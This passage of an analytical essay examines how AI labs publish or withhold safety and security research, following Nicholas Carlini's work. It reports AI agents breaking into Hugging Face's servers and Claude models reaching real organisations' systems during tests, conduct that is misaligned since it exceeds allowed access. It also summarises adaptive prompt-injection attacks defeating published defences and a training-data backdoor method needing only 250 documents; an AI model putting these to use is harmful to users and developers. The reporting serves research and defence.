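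Another reader of the January 2026 analysis made a more basic objection to comparing companies by the share of safety work in their output. DeepMind's share looks small because it does, and can freely publish, a lot of science unconnected with Gemini. The reader argued that the more important question is how much of a company's work on its most advanced language models concerns safety, and companies publish little of their work on those models. When the analyst asked whether better public data would help, the reader replied that the question needed data from inside the companies.

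The share can be misleading. Suppose a laboratory completes 20 safety papers and 80 others in a year, then tightens its rules.

| What the laboratory releases | Safety papers | Other papers | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 20 | 80 | 20% |
| All safety papers, a quarter of the others | 20 | 20 | 50% |
| Half the safety papers, a quarter of the others | 10 | 20 | 33% |

In the last row, reviewers have stopped ten safety papers, but the safety share has risen from 20% to 33% because they stopped a larger fraction of the other papers. The slight rise at DeepMind is therefore equally compatible with Carlini's complaint and with DeepMind releasing every safety paper its researchers wrote.

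Absolute numbers have the same weakness. A laboratory that completes 40 security papers and releases 20 looks the same as one that completes 20 and releases them all. Only a record of submitted papers and how reviewers handled them would show the difference. Even that record would miss papers that researchers never started because they expected a refusal, and edits that softened a finding before release.

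### OpenAI's researchers and the October 2026 dismissals

Accounts from OpenAI conflict, as does the evidence about DeepMind. *On closed-door AI safety research*, an essay that collects comments from people at the main laboratories, quotes Calvin French-Owen, who wrote after leaving OpenAI that most of its safety work went unpublished. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, said that it published most of its work relevant to extinction risk, but that others might feel more pressure. Steven Adler, a former employee, had met resistance on several projects that drew attention to such risks. Gao's caveat is similar to Carlini's remark about forcing his papers through.

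The essay also gives ordinary reasons for leaving safety work unpublished, such as the time it takes to write a good paper. Although its author generally wants companies to publish more, the essay argues against Carlini's default of openness in one case, saying that companies should withhold details of successful attacks on sufficiently capable models already in public use.

In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press story, gives both sides. OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It did not say what information was involved.

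Korbak said OpenAI objected to how he had communicated with METR, a nonprofit evaluator. OpenAI had brought in METR to investigate how its AI agents had broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, in July. Korbak replied that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on ways to ensure that AI systems can still be monitored. According to the researchers' letter, he had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believed that OpenAI had fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

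Both accounts could be partly true. A researcher can break a confidentiality rule while doing what he takes to be his job, and a company can enforce a genuine rule more harshly against people who have become inconvenient. The case differs from Carlini's because he complained about getting approval for papers, while OpenAI objected to how its employees had shared information with outsiders. The dismissals did not keep METR's detailed report on the break-in from the public, since METR had already published it in late August. The three researchers were more worried that their former colleagues would now be less willing to disagree openly about safety.

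## Carlini's work at Anthropic and what the company published or withheld

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) set out the company's approach to publication two years before Carlini joined, and it was still on the company's website in 2026. It divides research into three kinds. Capabilities research makes models better at tasks in general, and Anthropic generally doesn't publish it. Alignment capabilities research seeks ways to train models to be more helpful, honest and harmless. Alignment science checks how well such training works, partly by attacking the results. Anthropic wrote that it had focused on releasing "a steady stream of safety-oriented research", but this doesn't commit the company to publishing any particular result.

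This broadly matches what people at Anthropic told Carlini, but the reason differs. He understood that the company kept its training work private because that work did not count as research. In 2023, however, Anthropic called it research and said it withheld the work to avoid speeding up progress in AI. Either reason would keep a training recipe private, but they may lead to different decisions about a security finding. The first gives a company no grounds for hiding an attack, while the second, a concern about what others might do with the work, could easily extend to attacks.

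Some of Carlini's own work at Anthropic is hard to place in this scheme. In February 2026 he described how a team of Claude models, working in parallel, had built a C compiler. His account came out on the day Anthropic released Opus 4.6, the model he had used, and Willison called it the most convincing story so far about what that model could do. Chris Lattner, who created the Swift language, compared the compiler to the early work of a strong undergraduate team. Competitors can learn little from a demonstration like this about how to train a similar model, so it is compatible with the policy. But it also publicizes a capability, and Anthropic said in 2023 that it wanted to be "thoughtful" about such demonstrations.

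### Two papers from October 2025

Seven months after his post, Carlini was one of the main contributors to *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), which tested 12 published defences for language models against jailbreaks and prompt injections (malicious instructions hidden in what a model reads). Most of the defences' designers had reported that attacks almost never succeeded, but they had typically used fixed lists of old attacks, or automated attacks that took no account of the defence. In the new study, a program or a person proposed an attack, saw how the defended model responded, and revised it. These attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

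The figures below come from AgentDojo, a set of simulated office and travel tasks. The "fixed" columns give the success rate of a standard attack, and the "adaptive" columns give the success rate of an automated search with up to 800 queries per task.

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed | Gemini 2.5 Pro, adaptive | GPT-5 Mini, fixed | GPT-5 Mini, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
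| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |

Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. PIGuard and Google's Model Armor are filters that scan for suspicious text. MELON runs the model again without the user's request and raises an alarm if the model still attempts the same actions.

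The fixed attack never fooled GPT-5 Mini, even without a defence, so it could not show whether any defence helped. The adaptive attack fooled the undefended model 75% of the time. PIGuard resisted attacks best with Gemini, but it cut the share of ordinary tasks the assistant completed from 74% to 39%.

People were better attackers than the automated search. More than 500 took part in a competition with $20,000 in prizes. When the team compared the two on 29 scenarios, at least one person succeeded in every scenario, while the search succeeded in 69% of them.

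The team left out defences that choose the system's actions before it reads any untrusted text, including CaMeL, which Carlini had helped to design. Attacks on these defences would have been certain to fail in most of the chosen scenarios, although the team noted that such defences suit only some tasks and make an assistant less useful. The paper therefore gives strong evidence that the 12 defences it tested were much weaker than advertised, but none that every possible defence fails.

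Of the 14 authors, only Carlini worked at Anthropic, while two worked at OpenAI and six at Google DeepMind. So after Carlini had left, DeepMind let six of its researchers sign a paper in which both Gemini and a Google security product do badly. It is unknown how hard the six had to push for this.

The other paper, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), came from the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and Anthropic. Three of its 13 authors worked at Anthropic, and Carlini was a senior adviser on it. The paper is about attackers who plant documents on the web in the hope that a company will train a model on them. The documents teach the model a backdoor, meaning bad behaviour that appears only after a trigger phrase.

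In the study, 250 documents were enough to poison the largest model, which had 13 billion parameters and trained on 260 billion tokens. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%, which would make large models harder to poison because they train on more text. For this model, 0.1% would be 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of the length the researchers used.

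They trained 72 models from scratch, the smallest with 600 million parameters, on text that included 100, 250 or 500 documents in which gibberish followed the trigger. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250, even though those 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. The backdoor only made a model produce gibberish, and the researchers did not test whether it would survive the later training that turns a model into an assistant. In a related experiment, more training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor. The researchers published their method and results but withheld the code and data, which they thought might help attackers.

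Neither paper's main results include a Claude model. The first covers models from Google, OpenAI, Meta, xAI and Cohere. The second covers OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, two open models and the researchers' own models. So whatever its approval process was like, Anthropic did not have to approve main results that reflected badly on its own product.

Anthropic has released such news itself. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) describes how Claude models gained access to three organisations' real systems during tests. The blogger thezvi wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the company's August 2026 report revealed a lot that it did not have to disclose, assuming it had not silently left out the worst. But because a company controls the wording of its own reports, they are weak evidence that a researcher there could publish the same findings in his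 own words, which was the other half of Carlini's complaint about DeepMind.

### Criticism in public, and a second year

Carlini publicly criticised language models in *Are large language models worth it?* (2025), the written version of a conference keynote. He described harms he thought they were causing or soon would, including higher electricity prices near data centres, lost jobs, mass surveillance and chatbots that encourage suicidal users. He estimated that only 10 to 20% of the papers at the conference related to safety, and he asked the people making models more capable to work on safety instead. He also said that he would gain financially if language models succeeded, and that he believed he would quit if he thought the harms outweighed the benefits.

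This was only a mild test of what Anthropic would tolerate, because his most damaging examples concerned OpenAI's and xAI's products, and he took the warning of a "white collar blood bath" from Anthropic's chief executive. Still, he asked an audience of researchers whether anyone should be building the kind of product Anthropic sells.

By then he was spending about half his time on risks that he would once have classed as science fiction. One was automated hacking. He pointed to CyberGym, a test in which models look for known flaws in about a thousand programs. The best model had scored about 13% when the test came out, and Carlini wrote that Claude Sonnet 4.5 now reached 66% if it had thirty tries. He considered thirty tries fair, because an attacker can easily tell which one worked. If a model finds a certain flaw in only 5% of independent attempts, the chance that it finds the flaw at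 least once in thirty is

1 − 0.95³⁰ ≈ 0.79

Carlini expected models to start finding and exploiting unknown flaws in real software soon, and a few months later he was using Claude to do it. Conference Intel's *Black-hat LLMs* (2026) summarises a talk in which he described a critical flaw in the publishing system Ghost, several remotely exploitable ones in the Linux kernel, and hundreds of possible bugs he had not had time to check. A user in the forum thread *Claude Code cracks FreeBSD within four hours* quoted the credit "Nicholas Carlini using Claude, Anthropic" for a flaw in another operating system.

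Carlini's planned year at Anthropic ended in about March 2026, and he stayed. Risky Business' *Feature Interview* (2026) introduced him as an Anthropic employee on 24 April. In June, Willison cited an Axios report that he was one of three Anthropic employees meeting the US Commerce Department. It is less clear whether he was still at Anthropic in December.

Carlini does not appear to have explained publicly why he stayed at Anthropic. In March 2025 he wrote that he should rethink his plans if, a year later, full artificial general intelligence looked possible within a few years. By spring 2026 he was calling language models the most significant development in security since the internet. That claim is narrower than saying general intelligence is near, and it could as easily be a reason to stay at a company whose models he could examine before release as a reason to leave.

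### Project Glasswing

One of those models was Claude Mythos. According to OODA Loop's *How Anthropic Learned Mythos Was Too Dangerous for the Wild*, Carlini began testing it in February 2026, between events at a wedding in Bali, and was staggered by what it could do. On 7 April, Anthropic announced that it would not release Claude Mythos Preview to the general public. Through Project Glasswing, it gave a small group of partners access so they could find and fix flaws before attackers had a comparable tool.

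Anthropic was restricting access to the model, and it was also delaying the release of details about flaws the model had found until someone could repair them.

The delay is the easier of the two to defend, although the number of flaws makes the usual timetable hard to keep. Suppose a software project receives 200 valid reports at once and can repair five a week. After 90 days, or about 13 weeks, it has repaired 65, and publishing on schedule would expose the other 135. Maintainers were already under this pressure. Willison quoted Daniel Stenberg, who leads the widely used tool curl, as saying he was spending hours a day on security reports, many of them very good. Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* page links to a public dashboard for coordinated disclosure, so outsiders have some way to follow the process.

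A flaw is sometimes announced before its details are published. MadRobot's *An unreleased Anthropic AI found an 18-year-old hole in the firmware* (2026) reported one in the low-level software that most servers run on, while repairs might still take months. Google had found the same flaw, so withholding the details might not keep them secret for long, as with the ChatGPT flaw.

Restricting the model is more contentious. Willison thought it sounded necessary. But Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior Linux developer, had noticed AI-written reports changing from worthless to real about a month before the announcement, so publicly available models were already finding serious flaws. Withholding Mythos gave defenders a head start of uncertain length, but it also meant that Anthropic chose which defenders got access and that outside researchers could not examine the model itself for flaws.

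Within weeks the company was arguing for wider access. On 12 June the US government moved to shut down foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful models, after a jailbreak that Anthropic described as potentially "narrow" and "non-universal". JBizNews' *The Skeptic Anthropic Hired to Break Its AI Now Helps Calm Washington* noted that Carlini, who had spent the spring warning about these models as hacking tools, was now helping to defend their release. The two positions are compatible if he thought the safeguards were good enough. Axios reported that one way to resolve the dispute was for Anthropic to ensure that nobody could jailbreak its models. The results for the 12 defences Carlini had helped to test suggest that no company could have promised that.

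### HAWK and the December statement

Anthropic published some of Mythos's findings. On 28 July, *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack on HAWK, a candidate US standard for digital signatures meant to resist quantum computers. Working with one researcher, the model had found the attack in 60 hours, for about $100,000 in usage costs. The attack effectively halves HAWK's key strength. Cryptographers measure strength in bits, and each bit doubles an attacker's work, so halving a strength of 128 bits cuts the work from 2¹²⁸ steps to 2⁶⁴. HAWK had survived two years of expert review. Its designers withdrew it the day after publication, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026).

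Anthropic withheld the details of a later discovery. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI published the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026). While testing unreleased models, each company had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government first. They did not name the algorithms or publish their methods, but said that there was no immediate threat to the public and that the newer US standards designed to resist quantum computers were unaffected. Both companies moved up their own adoption of those standards to the first half of 2027. It is unclear whether Carlini worked on this research or on the HAWK attack.

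Nobody was using HAWK, so publishing the attack endangered no one, and it stopped a weak scheme from becoming a standard. The December weaknesses, by contrast, affect systems in daily use that organisations will need years to replace. Publishing the methods now would help attackers long before most defenders could respond.

This is the reasoning behind coordinated disclosure, and Carlini has followed it himself. He waited 90 days to publish the ChatGPT flaw, withheld the sizes of two OpenAI models, and put his name to a poisoning study released without code. He also accepts that some things are too dangerous to share freely. In a November 2025 essay, he wrote that he would never support restricting hammers or debuggers, but that nobody should be free to enrich uranium in a garage. Language models still felt like tools to him then, but he thought it would be irresponsible to rule out ever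 regarding them as potentially as harmful as a weapon. Moreover, his call for openness was about flaws in machine learning, not weaknesses in encryption that a model finds.

The December statement nevertheless departs from his earlier practice. In 2024 he and his colleagues published how their attack worked and withheld two numbers. Anthropic and OpenAI announced that attacks existed but not how they work, so other cryptographers cannot check whether related systems have the same weakness. After a US briefing, Britain's cybersecurity agency called the discovery new and valid, as The Record reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat...* (2026). But the public still had to guess which systems were affected. Bitcoin's price fell sharply, and the public learned only from a Financial Times report that the findings do not break RSA-2048, a standard used in online finance, according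 to Bloomingbit's *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048...* (2026).

The usual terms of coordinated disclosure don't fit either, because widely used cryptography has no single maker who can fix it and 90 days would be far too short. A longer wait is reasonable, but "until it is safe" could mean many years, because some organisations will always be slow to upgrade. The companies could set a publication date, or publish once a stated share of important systems has moved to the new standards. Otherwise, the methods may stay secret until someone less careful finds them.
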